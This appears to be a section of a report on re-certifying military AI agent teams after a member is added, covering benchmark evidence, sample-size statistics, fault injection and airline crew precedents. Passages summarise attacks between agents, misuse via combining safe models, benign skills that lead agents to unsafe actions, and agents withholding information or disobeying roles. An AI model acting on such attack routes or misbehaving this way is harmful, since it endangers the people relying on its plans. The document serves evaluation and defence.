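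More elaborate coordination often brings no benefit. *PACE* (2026) audits nine studies that compared teams of agents with simpler alternatives. It includes five systems that automate team coordination, which beat a single model answering once in only 28% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the system. A change in structure that an engineer expects to help may therefore leave the team no better off, or make it worse.

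### Changing the framework or the model

Developers usually build agent teams with a framework, a software library that handles things like how agents call tools and what information they receive when something goes wrong. Two frameworks can implement the same team structure with the same models, so moving a team from one to the other might not count as a change of roster or structure under the proposed rule.

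In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a move matters. They built the same team designs in three frameworks (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex) and ran each with three mid-priced models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). The three benchmarks, each with two subject areas, covered business tasks, resistance to attacks by another agent, and research and bargaining.

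The best and worst scores differed by an average of 14.2 percentage points when only the model changed, and by 12.4 points when only the framework changed. The largest difference that Emde and colleagues highlight was on travel tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 with smolagents and 59.5 with LlamaIndex.

Both averages somewhat overstate the true effects, because even three identical systems will have different best and worst scores if scores vary from run to run. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are noisy and advise readers to look at overall patterns instead of ranking individual pairs. The comparison covers only models of similar price and ability, so replacing a weak model with a much stronger one could easily matter more than changing the framework.

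The security results are the most relevant to replacing an agent. In this benchmark, one agent had to resist attacks from another during a conversation, and Emde and colleagues changed only the defender. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the defender resisted on travel-planning and real-estate tasks.

| Framework | Gemini-3.0-Flash, travel | GPT-5-mini, travel | Gemini-3.0-Flash, real estate | GPT-5-mini, real estate |
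|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 84.8 | 90.1 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| LangGraph | 60.0 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| LlamaIndex | 93.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 | 75.3 |

Replacing Gemini-3.0-Flash with GPT-5-mini made the defender safer in LangGraph and less safe in LlamaIndex. On real-estate tasks, the defender gained about five points in one framework and lost about 25 in the other. Some of these differences may be noise, but if they hold up, whether GPT-5-mini is the safer replacement depends on the framework it runs in.

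A change can also improve one property and damage another. With Gemini-3.0-Flash, switching from LangGraph to LlamaIndex raised resistance to attack on travel tasks from 60.0% to 93.8%. The same switch lowered the score on a separate benchmark of ordinary travel tasks from 85.8 to 74.7, which a retest of security alone would have missed.

Emde and colleagues traced one odd result to the interaction between GPT-5-mini and the smolagents framework, which requires an agent to call a tool at every step. GPT-5-mini repeatedly asked the user for clarification. After it reached the limit on questions, it misread the error message and tried the same call up to 23 times. No other combination of model and framework behaved this way. The behavior hurt cost more than scores. GPT-5-mini often used at least ten times as much text as the other models, but it did better on mortgage tasks with smolagents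 than with either alternative.

The title of Orogat and colleagues' paper suggests a similar conclusion about design and models, but their experiments support it less strongly. They held the model fixed in most tests, so they could not compare the model's influence with the design's. In one test of memory they varied both, and which mattered more depended on the task. A different memory design raised the score for recalling facts from 33.2 to 44.9, while a stronger model barely changed it. For understanding very long texts, the stronger model raised the score from 30.4 to 46.8.

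They also gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini various job titles, such as "data scientist" or "engineer", and its results on data-analysis tasks hardly changed. When they gave it a detailed expert procedure, its score on one task (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from about 42 to at least 96. An organisation chart would show an agent's new title but might not show an edit to its instructions. A rule based only on the chart could therefore reopen an assurance case over a harmless change of title and miss an edit that transforms the agent's work.

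Another experiment by Orogat and colleagues is relevant to the strict interfaces that make some guarantees possible. They compared agents that wrote a plan in free text with agents that had to use a fixed format. The fixed format reduced accuracy by up to 32 points. They attribute the loss mainly to plans that broke the format, which the software could not read. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 lost 26 points on mathematics problems without ever breaking the format.

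The newest models tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, also never broke the format, and their accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. Strict interfaces may therefore reduce a team's accuracy much less than they once did. The old problem could still return if a headquarters replaced a strong model with a smaller one, perhaps to run it on a vehicle without a network connection.

### Faulty members and agents that check

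By the measure Kim and colleagues used in their experiments, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times. The researchers attribute the difference to checking, since a central orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. An orchestrator that only merged its subagents' outputs would presumably offer less protection. If so, switching off the orchestrator's checks could let more errors through even if every agent and reporting line stayed in place.

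*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested six systems on four kinds of task, with mistakes deliberately inserted into some agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, in which one agent directs others that also talk among themselves, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. The models are now old, so the sizes of these losses are a poor guide to current teams, but the advantage of having one agent in charge agrees with the newer work.

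The same study gives one of the clearest examples of an addition that made teams more reliable. The researchers let agents challenge one another's outputs and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. These measures recovered up to 96.4% of the errors caused by the faulty agents. That figure is the best case, and the researchers had inserted the errors, which may make them easier to spot than natural ones.

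That result also suggests what a team could lose if somebody later removed its inspector. None of the experiments here tests this directly by removing a useful agent from a working team and measuring the effect, so the case for reopening assurance after a removal still rests on reasoning from examples.

Shao and colleagues studied unreliable newcomers in a second version of their expanding team. Four of the seven added agents had defects that their descriptions concealed. One was described as able to search the web, but its tools always returned errors. Another was described as exceptional at programming but could not run any code. A document agent could write files but not read documents, and a multimedia agent described as able to handle video had tools only for audio.

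As these agents joined, a team led by Gemini-3-Pro without any preparation deteriorated sharply. The smaller Qwen3-30B, prepared with practice tasks, kept its team stable and even improved it slightly. Certifying each new agent individually would have helped, since a basic test would have exposed all four defects. The experiment therefore supports checking new agents more than retesting the whole team. It also shows that even a strong orchestrator does not reliably work around defective agents without preparation.

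Some of what is learned about a team can remain useful after its orchestrator is replaced. Shao and colleagues gave the notes written by the Qwen orchestrator to a different model, Gemini-3-Flash, without adapting them. The ten-agent team then answered 58.8% of the GAIA questions. When Gemini-3-Flash used notes from its own practice, the team answered 62.4%, or six more questions. Knowledge about the agents' strengths and limits apparently carried over quite well, even though the new orchestrator used it differently. Certifiers could reasonably start from the old evidence after such a replacement, but the test does not show that this evidence would be enough.

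### Combining parts that are safe alone

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the experiment on vulnerable code that Hammond and colleagues cite. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. Because the more capable model could receive only requests that looked harmless, they conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to misuse without producing anything malicious.

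This is weaker evidence about changes in a team's membership than about combinations of models in general, because nobody added a model to an established team. The closest military parallel to the hostile user would be an insider or intruder who could send tasks to several agents. Adding an agent would give that person another set of abilities to exploit, even if the team behaved perfectly for everyone else.

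More recent work looks at skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that give an agent a new ability without changing which agents are on the team. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) points out that an agent can use every installed skill in the same session. Two skills might therefore create a risk that neither creates alone. For example, one might read confidential files and the other send messages outside the organisation.

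In the paper, "individually safe" means only that a skill does not by itself contain any of ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. A program can check a whole set of skills against the same list, so this is one of the few checks that a headquarters could easily repeat after every change. A pass would rule out only those ten combinations. If a set failed, the agent could do something dangerous, but the check would not show that it ever would.

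*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the actions of agents given neutral text, randomly chosen harmless skills, or harmless skills matched to the task. Random skills led to more unsafe actions than neutral text in 11 of 15 configurations. That is fairly weak evidence by itself, since 15 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 11 heads about 6% of the time. Matched skills had a more consistent effect and produced the highest rates of unsafe action.

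If that result holds more widely, it is a problem for certification, because the skills most likely to change an agent's behaviour are those relevant to its job, which a unit would most want to install. Reviewing each skill for harmful content would not solve this, because the skills in the experiment were benign. The experiment concerned skills given to agents, so it cannot show how far one member's unsafe action would spread through a team.

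### From benchmarks to a headquarters

The results from frameworks and rearranged connections show that certifying each agent separately does not always assure the team as a whole. If it always did, it would do so for travel bookings as well as for targeting. But the share of benchmark changes that did harm is weak evidence of how often a change would harm a planning team. The researchers chose their changes to learn about design, and several experiments deliberately included faulty agents or badly matched structures. A unit that selected its additions carefully might do much better.

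The tasks also differ from military command in ways that could make the results too optimistic or too pessimistic. Most benchmark questions have an answer that a program can check, and the team starts each one afresh. The planning team would keep its history for weeks, so a bad assumption could affect many later plans. But experienced staff officers would review its plans and might catch mistakes that counted as failures in these experiments. Only a few tests included an opponent, and none of those opponents had the resources of a hostile state.

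None of these experiments changed the membership of a military AI team. Armed forces may have run such trials without publishing them. Researchers could design public benchmarks that test this more directly without classified data, for instance by inventing campaigns and asking retired planners to score the team's results before and after an agent joins.

The planning game in Kim and colleagues' study is probably the nearest available substitute, though not a very close one. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent in that game, because each step depended on earlier steps and the agents had to divide a connected chain of reasoning. A campaign plan has similar chains, since a brigade cannot advance before its fuel arrives. It also has parts that specialists can work on separately, as they could in the financial analysis task, where centralised teams did so well. Whether a fourth subagent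 would help or hurt the planning team depends on which kind of work dominates, and that may change from one campaign to the next.

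## How much testing a changed team needs

Nobody can tell in advance whether the air-defence agent will help or hurt the planning team, so the headquarters has to test the enlarged team. The number of runs it needs depends on the question. Testers compare the new team with the old one to find out whether behaviour has changed. They compare the new team with a standard to find out whether it is acceptable, and the old team's results are irrelevant to that question. They vary one part of the team and hold everything else fixed to find out what caused a difference.

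A real change can be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared AI models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with a margin of ten percentage points for treating the versions as equally hard. Four models had a detectable gap between the languages, but none of these gaps exceeded 4.8 points. Performance can also be unacceptable without having changed. If the old planning team got a third of its plans wrong and the new one does the same, neither is fit for use.

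### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose the old team fails on one planning problem out of 20, and the enlarged team on three out of 20. These results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points in the failure rate to a rise of about 30. An ordinary significance test would not detect a difference, and a hurried tester might mistakenly report that the new agent had no effect.

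An ordinary statistical test assumes that the two teams perform equally and checks whether the results contradict this. A very small test is unlikely to detect a difference even if one exists, so a unit that wanted a clean report would have an incentive to test as little as possible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) raises this objection about models that developers have shrunk to save computing power, and states that failing to find a difference is not evidence of equivalence.

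Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. Testers first declare a margin, the smallest difference they would care about, and then assume that the teams differ by at least that much. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new team is worse by the margin or more, and one to rule out that it is better by the margin or more. A headquarters that would welcome an improvement needs only the first test. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the effect of equivalence testing as shifting the burden of proof, which the reopening rule also does.

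The number of test runs needed depends largely on the margin chosen. If both teams really fail 5% of the time, it takes about 235 runs per team to show that the new one is less than five points worse, and about 1,470 to show that it is less than two points worse, assuming a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success. The five-point margin allows the failure rate to almost double, so setting the margin is a military judgement as well as a statistical one. Whoever sets it should do so before seeing any results, because otherwise they could pick a margin that the results happen to satisfy.

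### How much a team varies when nothing has changed

The same team can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Testers need to measure this run-to-run variance before they attribute a difference in results to a new agent.

In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) set out to compare ways for agents to learn from one another's failed attempts. One version of their system shared nothing, another gave the agent a summary of earlier failures, and another warned the agent whenever it repeated an action that had already failed. Each version tried the same 100 simulated customer-service tasks twice, with Claude Haiku 4.5 playing both the assistant and the customer.

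On the first attempt, the sharing mechanisms had no earlier failures to share, so any gap between versions was probably noise. The researchers also paired the comparison by giving both versions the same tasks and counting the tasks that only one of them solved. They then repeated the whole experiment. The table shows the gaps on the first attempt, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Original runs | Repeat | Combined |
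|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing minus warnings | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Summary minus no sharing | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Summary minus warnings | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

In the original runs, the no-sharing and warning versions got different results on 32 of the 100 tasks, although they sent equivalent requests to the model. The 18-point gap between the summary and warning versions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy at first suspected that the summary design had a small real effect, but withdrew the finding when the gap reversed slightly in the repeat.

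With both rounds combined, the confidence intervals for these gaps extended to about 15 points, which the paper treats as a noise floor for this model and benchmark. That floor doesn't transfer to other models or benchmarks. In smaller trials of 30 tasks, the gaps were close to zero on airline tasks but as large as 20 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the retail tasks. A headquarters would have to measure its own team's variance.

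The model's randomness alone seems to account for little of the noise, since two runs of the same version differed by at most about three points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also point to the simulated customer, because a change in the wording of its opening message could change the rest of the conversation. Members of a planning team would presumably affect one another in the same way.

Richard and colleagues cite this experiment for the claim that seven of ten recent coordination architectures report effects below the run-to-run noise threshold. The count is in the paper, but it shows less than they suggest. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy took ten results from eight papers and compared them all with the noise in their own retail tests. Nobody measured the variance of the other systems, and one of the results is a text-similarity score, not a success rate. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison motivation,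 "not a verdict", and accept that any of the effects may be real in its original setting.

The word "floor" is also misleading, because noise in an average shrinks as testers add runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy themselves calculate that about 1,000 paired tasks would usually be enough to detect a five-point gain on the retail benchmark. An effect smaller than 15 points may be real but too small for a test of 100 tasks to detect.

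These results still matter for the reopening rule. Some published advantages of one team structure over another may be noise, in which case rearranging a team matters less than the literature suggests. But a small retest that finds no harm is just as unreliable. The retail benchmark has 114 public tasks, and running each once per team would usually reveal only differences of 15 points or more, so a new agent could spoil one plan in ten without being noticed.

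Testers are more likely to detect a rise in failures if they concentrate on the problems the change is most likely to affect. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend separately scoring the runs in which the shared record already contains something. In the planning team, the orchestrator might consult the air-defence agent on one problem in five, and the failure rate on those problems might rise from 5% to 25%. Across all problems, the rate would rise only from 5% to 9%, which takes about 640 runs per team to detect. Testing only the problems on which the agent is consulted would take about 50 runs per team. Testers should still sample the other problems, because the new agent could influence results there through shared memory.

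### Two sample-size calculations

The headquarters might accept a changed team only if fewer than 1% of its plans contain a serious failure, such as sending a brigade where it cannot refuel. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n runs without a serious failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. After 299 clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If they want to allow for one serious failure, they need 473 runs in total, and they should decide this before testing starts. Showing a rate below one in a thousand at the same confidence level takes 2,995 clean runs.

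The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, the team stays the same throughout, the scorers recognise every serious failure, and the test problems are a random sample of those the team will face. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) shows how to respect the last assumption. Its detector found no instance of one timing error in 600 records of agent teams, which puts the upper limit on the error's rate at 0.61%, using a slightly stricter, two-sided interval. The software could interpret only about half of the collection, and the paper does not apply the limit to the other half.

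A team can meet the standard and still be likely to fail this test. One that seriously fails in only 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, has about a 78% chance of at least one such failure in 299 runs. A headquarters that expects its team to be only somewhat better than the standard should plan for many more runs.

The other calculation concerns change. Let the old team fail on 5% of problems (counting failures of any kind) and the new one on 10%. For two independent sets of runs, the number needed per team is approximately:

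n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to 80% power, meaning testers would miss a real doubling one time in five. The formula gives about 435 runs per team, or 870 in all. With 200 problems per team, the number in the planning team's original exercises, testers would miss the doubling slightly more than half the time.

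If an experienced officer needed half an hour to score each plan, 870 plans would take 435 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. The headquarters could halve the work by reusing the old team's scores if the problems, the scoring and the rest of the test are unchanged. Comparing the two teams problem by problem also reduces the testing needed when both tend to fail on the same problems.

*AgentAssay* (2026) claims much larger savings when developers retest an agent after changing its instructions, tools, model or orchestration. According to the paper, its method needs four to seven times fewer trials for stable agents and cuts costs by 78% to 100%. At least some checks cost nothing because they analyse recordings of earlier runs. Recordings of the three-agent team can't show what the fourth agent will do, so this saving would be available only after the enlarged team had been run and recorded.

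### When runs are not independent

If the planning team wrongly concludes on its first problem that a bridge is down and remembers this, it may route every later brigade around that bridge. A tester who counted the next 50 plans as 50 separate failures would overstate the evidence, as would one who counted 50 separate successes that all depended on one correct guess. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are.

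Statisticians often correct for this with a design effect. When runs come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, 300 runs from 30 simulated campaigns of 10 plans each, with a correlation of 0.2, carry about as much information as 107 independent runs, which is far short of 299.

Testers could restore the same saved memory before every run, so that what the team remembers from one run doesn't affect the next. But they would then learn only how the team performs from that starting point, and a team three weeks into a campaign may behave quite differently. It would be better to save the memory at many points in several exercises, pick one of these at random to start each run, and report how much the results depend on the starting point.

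Repeating one problem 299 times doesn't solve the difficulty either, because it tests the team only on that problem. Repeats do measure consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, although both have the same average accuracy. Staff could learn to keep the consistent agent away from problems it can't handle.

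Averages can also hide how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so it gives 0.99 both to an agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of runs and to one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A commander would want to see the rate and the severity separately.

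### Testing combinations of settings

The headquarters may also want to know whether the enlarged team works under different settings. It might have to decide whether the agents share a memory, whether the strike agent may query the supply agent directly, and whether the orchestrator checks answers or only merges them. Ten such choices, each with two options, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, recommend combinatorial interaction testing for this kind of problem. Their main example is a network of satellites that track ships. Testers make sure that every combination of settings for each small group of choices appears in at least one test, rather than testing every combination of all the choices. For ten choices, six tests are enough to cover every pair.

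| Test | Choices switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

A and J are both off in test 1 and both on in test 4. A is on and J is off in tests 2 and 3, and the reverse is true in tests 5 and 6. The tests cover all four of these combinations for each of the 45 pairs. The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of choices, so adding more choices requires few extra tests.

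The saving depends on the assumption that most failures need only one or two settings to trigger them, which has not been validated for teams of agents. Any three choices have eight possible combinations of settings, so six tests must miss at least two of them. Richard and colleagues consider the assumption least tested for choices about structure and coordination, which are the ones the headquarters would vary.

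The method also assumes that a failure appears whenever its trigger does. If a bad pair of settings spoils only one plan in five, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time. Running each test 14 times would raise the chance of seeing it at least once to more than 95%, for a total of 84 runs, which is still far fewer than 870.

Lanus and colleagues describe a framework and report no experiments. They suggest testing small components exhaustively and the assembled system more sparingly, because each realistic run costs more. They leave for future research whether low-level test results can predict the success of a whole mission. A command that certified only its new agent would be assuming that such results can predict it.

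### Testing the handovers

Ordinary planning problems may seldom produce the garbled or missing messages that do the most damage. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that testers create many communication faults on purpose because they are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

In one technique, fuzzing, a tester makes small changes to many messages and looks for unexpected reactions. The tester might change "day three" to "day five" in the supply agent's report, remove a unit's name, or insert a sentence that reads like an order. Richard and colleagues propose measuring how the receiving agents respond, which would show at which handovers a distortion grows or dies out.

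Fault injection places a known fault at a chosen point. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 controlled runs of five agent systems with ten types of fault, including slow or misdirected messages between agents, and matches the faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same inputs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a fault-injection tool that can disturb messages between agents and keeps aligned records of the normal and disturbed runs, but users have to compare the records themselves.

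For the planning team, a tester could take a successful run, change the supply agent's answer to report half the brigade's real fuel, and let the orchestrator continue. The orchestrator might detect the discrepancy and repeat the query, or produce a plan using the wrong figure without flagging any doubt. Running the same test with and without the air-defence agent would show whether adding it had made the team worse at catching errors.

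*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but differ in what information the agent could see. If a later query returned the correct fuel figure and the orchestrator ignored it, the team has a problem with checking. If no other source mentioned fuel, the orchestrator could not have found the error and needs a way to do so.

Richard and colleagues suggest choosing which faults to inject by working through the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025), which sorts 14 failure modes into three categories.

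| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
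| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Testers can build a test for a failure mode by altering a correct message from a successful run or by replaying a failure from an earlier trial. *Aegis* (2025) automates the first method to produce many failures whose origin is known.

The team's structure can help testers decide where to start. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another until they abandoned a correct minority view. In another case, agents working in sequence passed along thin evidence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking it. These are single cases, but they suggest that testers should check for false consensus when subagents can newly talk to each other directly, and for missing verification when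 an agent is added to a sequence.

The taxonomy is a good but incomplete checklist. *Verified Detection* places timing errors outside it, such as those that could arise if two subagents updated the shared table of brigade positions at once. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that occur when agents keep private memories and serve different principals, as they would in a coalition. For example, a lead agent may never discover that a partner's agent has the capability it needs. Testers also should not use published frequencies to decide how often to inject each fault, because, as *Maat* (2026) notes, the percentages differ between revisions of the taxonomy.

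### Finding the cause

A failure that arises naturally is much harder to trace than one testers inject, because they know where an injected fault started. Running the team again may not reproduce the failure, so *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) argues for saving the team's state during each run, which a plain message log doesn't do. Even with a complete record, people may reasonably disagree about which step caused the failure, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found among annotators with professional experience of AI systems.

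Testers can restore the team from a state saved just before a suspicious message, then run the rest of the task several times with only that message corrected and several times with it unchanged. If most corrected runs succeed and most uncorrected runs fail, the message probably mattered. Testers can also remove the air-defence agent and run the original team on the same problems. A return to the old failure rate would suggest that adding the agent caused the extra failures, but it would not show whether the agent gave bad advice or the orchestrator had started dividing the task badly.

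If the enlarged team meets the standard with room to spare, the commander can use it without knowing why it plans differently. If it falls short, the headquarters needs to know the cause to decide whether to repair the new agent, rewrite the orchestrator's instructions or go back to three subagents.

### An evidence package for one added subagent

After the air-defence agent is added, a tester could submit the following package. The sizes come from the calculations above and would change with the headquarters' own standards.

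| Item | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | Models, instructions, tools, permissions, connections and saved memories of both teams | Identifies exactly what the evidence covers |
| Solo test | The air-defence agent's results on its own specialist problems | Catches basic defects cheaply |
| Criteria | Pass marks, margins and definitions of failure, dated before testing | Prevents testers from fitting the standard to the results |
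| Noise measurement | Two rounds of the old team on the same problems | Shows how far results vary without a change |
| Comparison | 435 problems attempted by both teams | Detects a rise in failures from 5% to 10% |
| Acceptability test | 299 runs of the new team without a serious failure | Supports a serious-failure rate below 1% |
| Settings test | Six configurations, run 14 times each | Looks for harmful pairs of settings |
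| Handover tests | The same injected faults with and without the new agent | Shows whether the team still catches errors |
| Argument | Reasons for applying these results to the coming campaign, and known gaps | Connects the evidence to the claims |

The first 299 of the new team's 435 comparison runs could double as the acceptability test, if the tester declares this in advance. If the orchestrator consults the air-defence agent on one problem in five, the comparison would also include about 87 of those problems, more than the 50 needed to detect the large local rise in failures described earlier. A program could check every plan for contradictions, such as a brigade in two places at once, so officers would only have to score the qualities that need judgement.

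Someone who knows the campaign as well as the statistics should make the argument. If all 435 problems were set in open desert and the next operation is in a city, the sample sizes don't help predict how the team will perform there. That person should also state how old the team's memory was in the tests and how long the headquarters expects to use the team before checking it again.

A unit that has to decide overnight could submit a much smaller package with a weaker claim. Under the same assumptions, 59 clean runs would support a claim that the serious-failure rate is below 5%. The package could also include a solo test and a few injected faults. The commander would then accept a risk of up to one seriously flawed plan in 20, and could assign staff to review the plans accordingly.

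## Records of human crews, military accidents and agent incidents

Scoring 435 planning problems for one added subagent could take a staff officer more than five weeks, so a headquarters will reasonably ask whether teams fail more often in service after a change. No armed force appears to have published failure records for a team of AI agents before and after a change of members. The closest substitutes are records of human crews, whose members change constantly; official inquiries into military accidents; and an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that were supposed to work alone began to work together.

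### Crews that qualify together and crews that qualify apart

The US Army qualifies each tank crew as a whole, by live fire. Armoured units have generally treated the vehicle commander and gunner as the core of the crew, so a crew that loses either one has to qualify again, but it can usually replace a driver or loader without doing so. The exact conditions and exceptions depend on the edition of the gunnery manual. The U.S. Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025) announced the first revision in ten years, with many changes, and two months later the U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025) described the new edition as still awaiting publication. Anyone citing these conditions as a precedent should check which edition is in force.

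This practice resembles Richard and colleagues' reopening rule, except that their rule treats every change of membership alike, while the Army's practice depends on which crew position changes. A headquarters that copied the Army would retest the planning team fully after replacing the orchestrator and more lightly after replacing a subagent that had a narrow job. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone in a tank knows what a driver does, while Shao and colleagues found that a new specialist could change how an orchestrator used the rest of its team.

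The new manual also prescribes the target type, the range and the firing vehicle's posture for each engagement, so a crew that requalifies under it should face much the same test as any other crew. A standing set of planning problems would give a headquarters the same advantage.

Some Army analysis treats skill as mostly individual. *Gunnery Predictive Analysis* relates crews' ratings of their own proficiency to their qualification. It concludes that one crew depends mainly on its commander, and that its gunnery would probably get much worse if he left, unless a commander of equal skill replaced him. That exception assumes a commander's skill transfers intact to a new crew. A certifier who tests only the new agent makes the same assumption about the agent's skill. But the prediction comes from self-ratings, and nobody checked it by having the crew shoot with a new commander.

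Airlines qualify pilots on the assumption that their skill transfers from one crew to another. In the early 1990s, US airline pilots had to pass simulator or aircraft checks and ground-school tests for each new crew position and type of aircraft. Captains then took a proficiency check every six months, and first officers took one every year. These checks qualified individuals, and an airline could pair a captain with a first officer he had never met. This closely resembles certifying each AI agent once and then combining certified agents freely.

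The National Transportation Safety Board's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) reports that the average passenger in 1986–88 had a 99.999982% chance of surviving a flight. This is a serious point against the reopening rule, since it shows that teams of separately certified members, such as airline crews, can be reliable even when their membership changes every few days.

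Airlines could do this partly because they standardised how pilots work together. Both pilots know who handles the controls, who reads the checklist and which callouts to expect, so a captain can rely on a stranger to make the right callouts at the right height. These procedures are the human counterpart of a typed and enforced interface, but they are enforced less strictly, because a pilot can forget a callout and carry on, while a program can be built to stop if one is missing.

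### Accidents on the first day together

Newly paired airline crews may have been more likely to crash, even with standard procedures. The NTSB selected 37 of 293 US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990, keeping those that it had investigated in depth and in which it considered the crew's actions a cause or contributing factor. It then looked up how long the captain and first officer had flown together, but the files recorded this in fewer than half of the 37 cases.

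The Board asked four airlines how long their crews stayed together in one month of 1993, to find out how common new pairings were on ordinary flights. If the average pair makes n flights together, about one flight in n is a pair's first. The table compares these estimates with the accidents.

| | Accident crews | Estimated share of ordinary operations |
|---|---|---|
| First flight together | 7 of 16 (44%) | 2.8% to 10.5%, four airlines |
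| First day together | 11 of 15 (73%) | 6.8% and 30.3%, two airlines |

These figures suggest that a first flight was between six and seven times as likely as a later one to end in such an accident, based on the airline where new pairings were most common. The accident crews had seven first flights and nine later ones, while that airline had about 10.5 first flights for every 89.5 later ones. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the estimate. The same calculation for the airline with the fewest new pairings gives about 27 times. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because even at the highest estimated rate of new pairings, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 16 flights would include seven or more first flights.

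The missing records are a bigger worry than chance, because investigators may have been more likely to record how long a crew had flown together when the answer was striking. If none of the 22 crews with missing records was on its first day, the true share is 11 of 37, or 30%. That is almost exactly the rate of first days at the small passenger airline in the comparison, so the excess would disappear for airlines of that kind. It would still be well above the 6.8% at the major airline. This extreme case is improbable, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing records.

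New pairings also tend to coincide with other risks. More than half of the first officers in these accidents were in their first year in the job, and a new first officer will often be flying with an unfamiliar captain. Crews may also change more often at small airlines, where training and equipment might differ. The NTSB could not separate these influences with so few accidents. It also found that half of the captains had been awake for more than 12 hours and that 17 of the 31 flights with known schedules were running late, neither of which has an obvious connection to pairing.

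One of the Board's findings is relevant to structure changes because it concerns the roles within a crew. Captains and first officers normally take turns flying, and the pilot who isn't flying monitors the other and challenges mistakes. In 30 of the 37 accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. The Board suspected that captains take over in bad weather or while taxiing, so it excluded the accidents in which such circumstances might explain the pattern. The captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15 accidents, although an even split would be expected.

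The same two people thus appear to have been less safe in one arrangement than in the other, probably because a junior pilot finds it hard to contradict a senior one. In 31 of the 37 accidents, somebody failed to catch or challenge a colleague's error, and the errors that most often went unchallenged were captains' failures to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach. AI agents have no careers to protect, but an orchestrator might still instruct subagents in ways that discourage them from questioning its plan. If so, reversing who checks whom could weaken a team even if its members stay the same.

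The Board responded to its findings with recommendations on training and procedures. Airlines don't requalify a crew whenever its pilots swap roles, because they train pilots for both roles in advance. A headquarters could similarly test the planning team in several arrangements before fielding it, then switch between them without reassessing the team each time.

A sevenfold increase in risk also matters more when the underlying risk is high. If an airline flight has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident, the increase raises it to seven in a million, and testing every new pair would cost a great deal for a small gain. If a planning team already fails on 5% of problems, the same increase would raise its failure rate to 35%. The airlines' tolerance of new pairings is therefore a poor precedent for agent teams until those teams are much more reliable.

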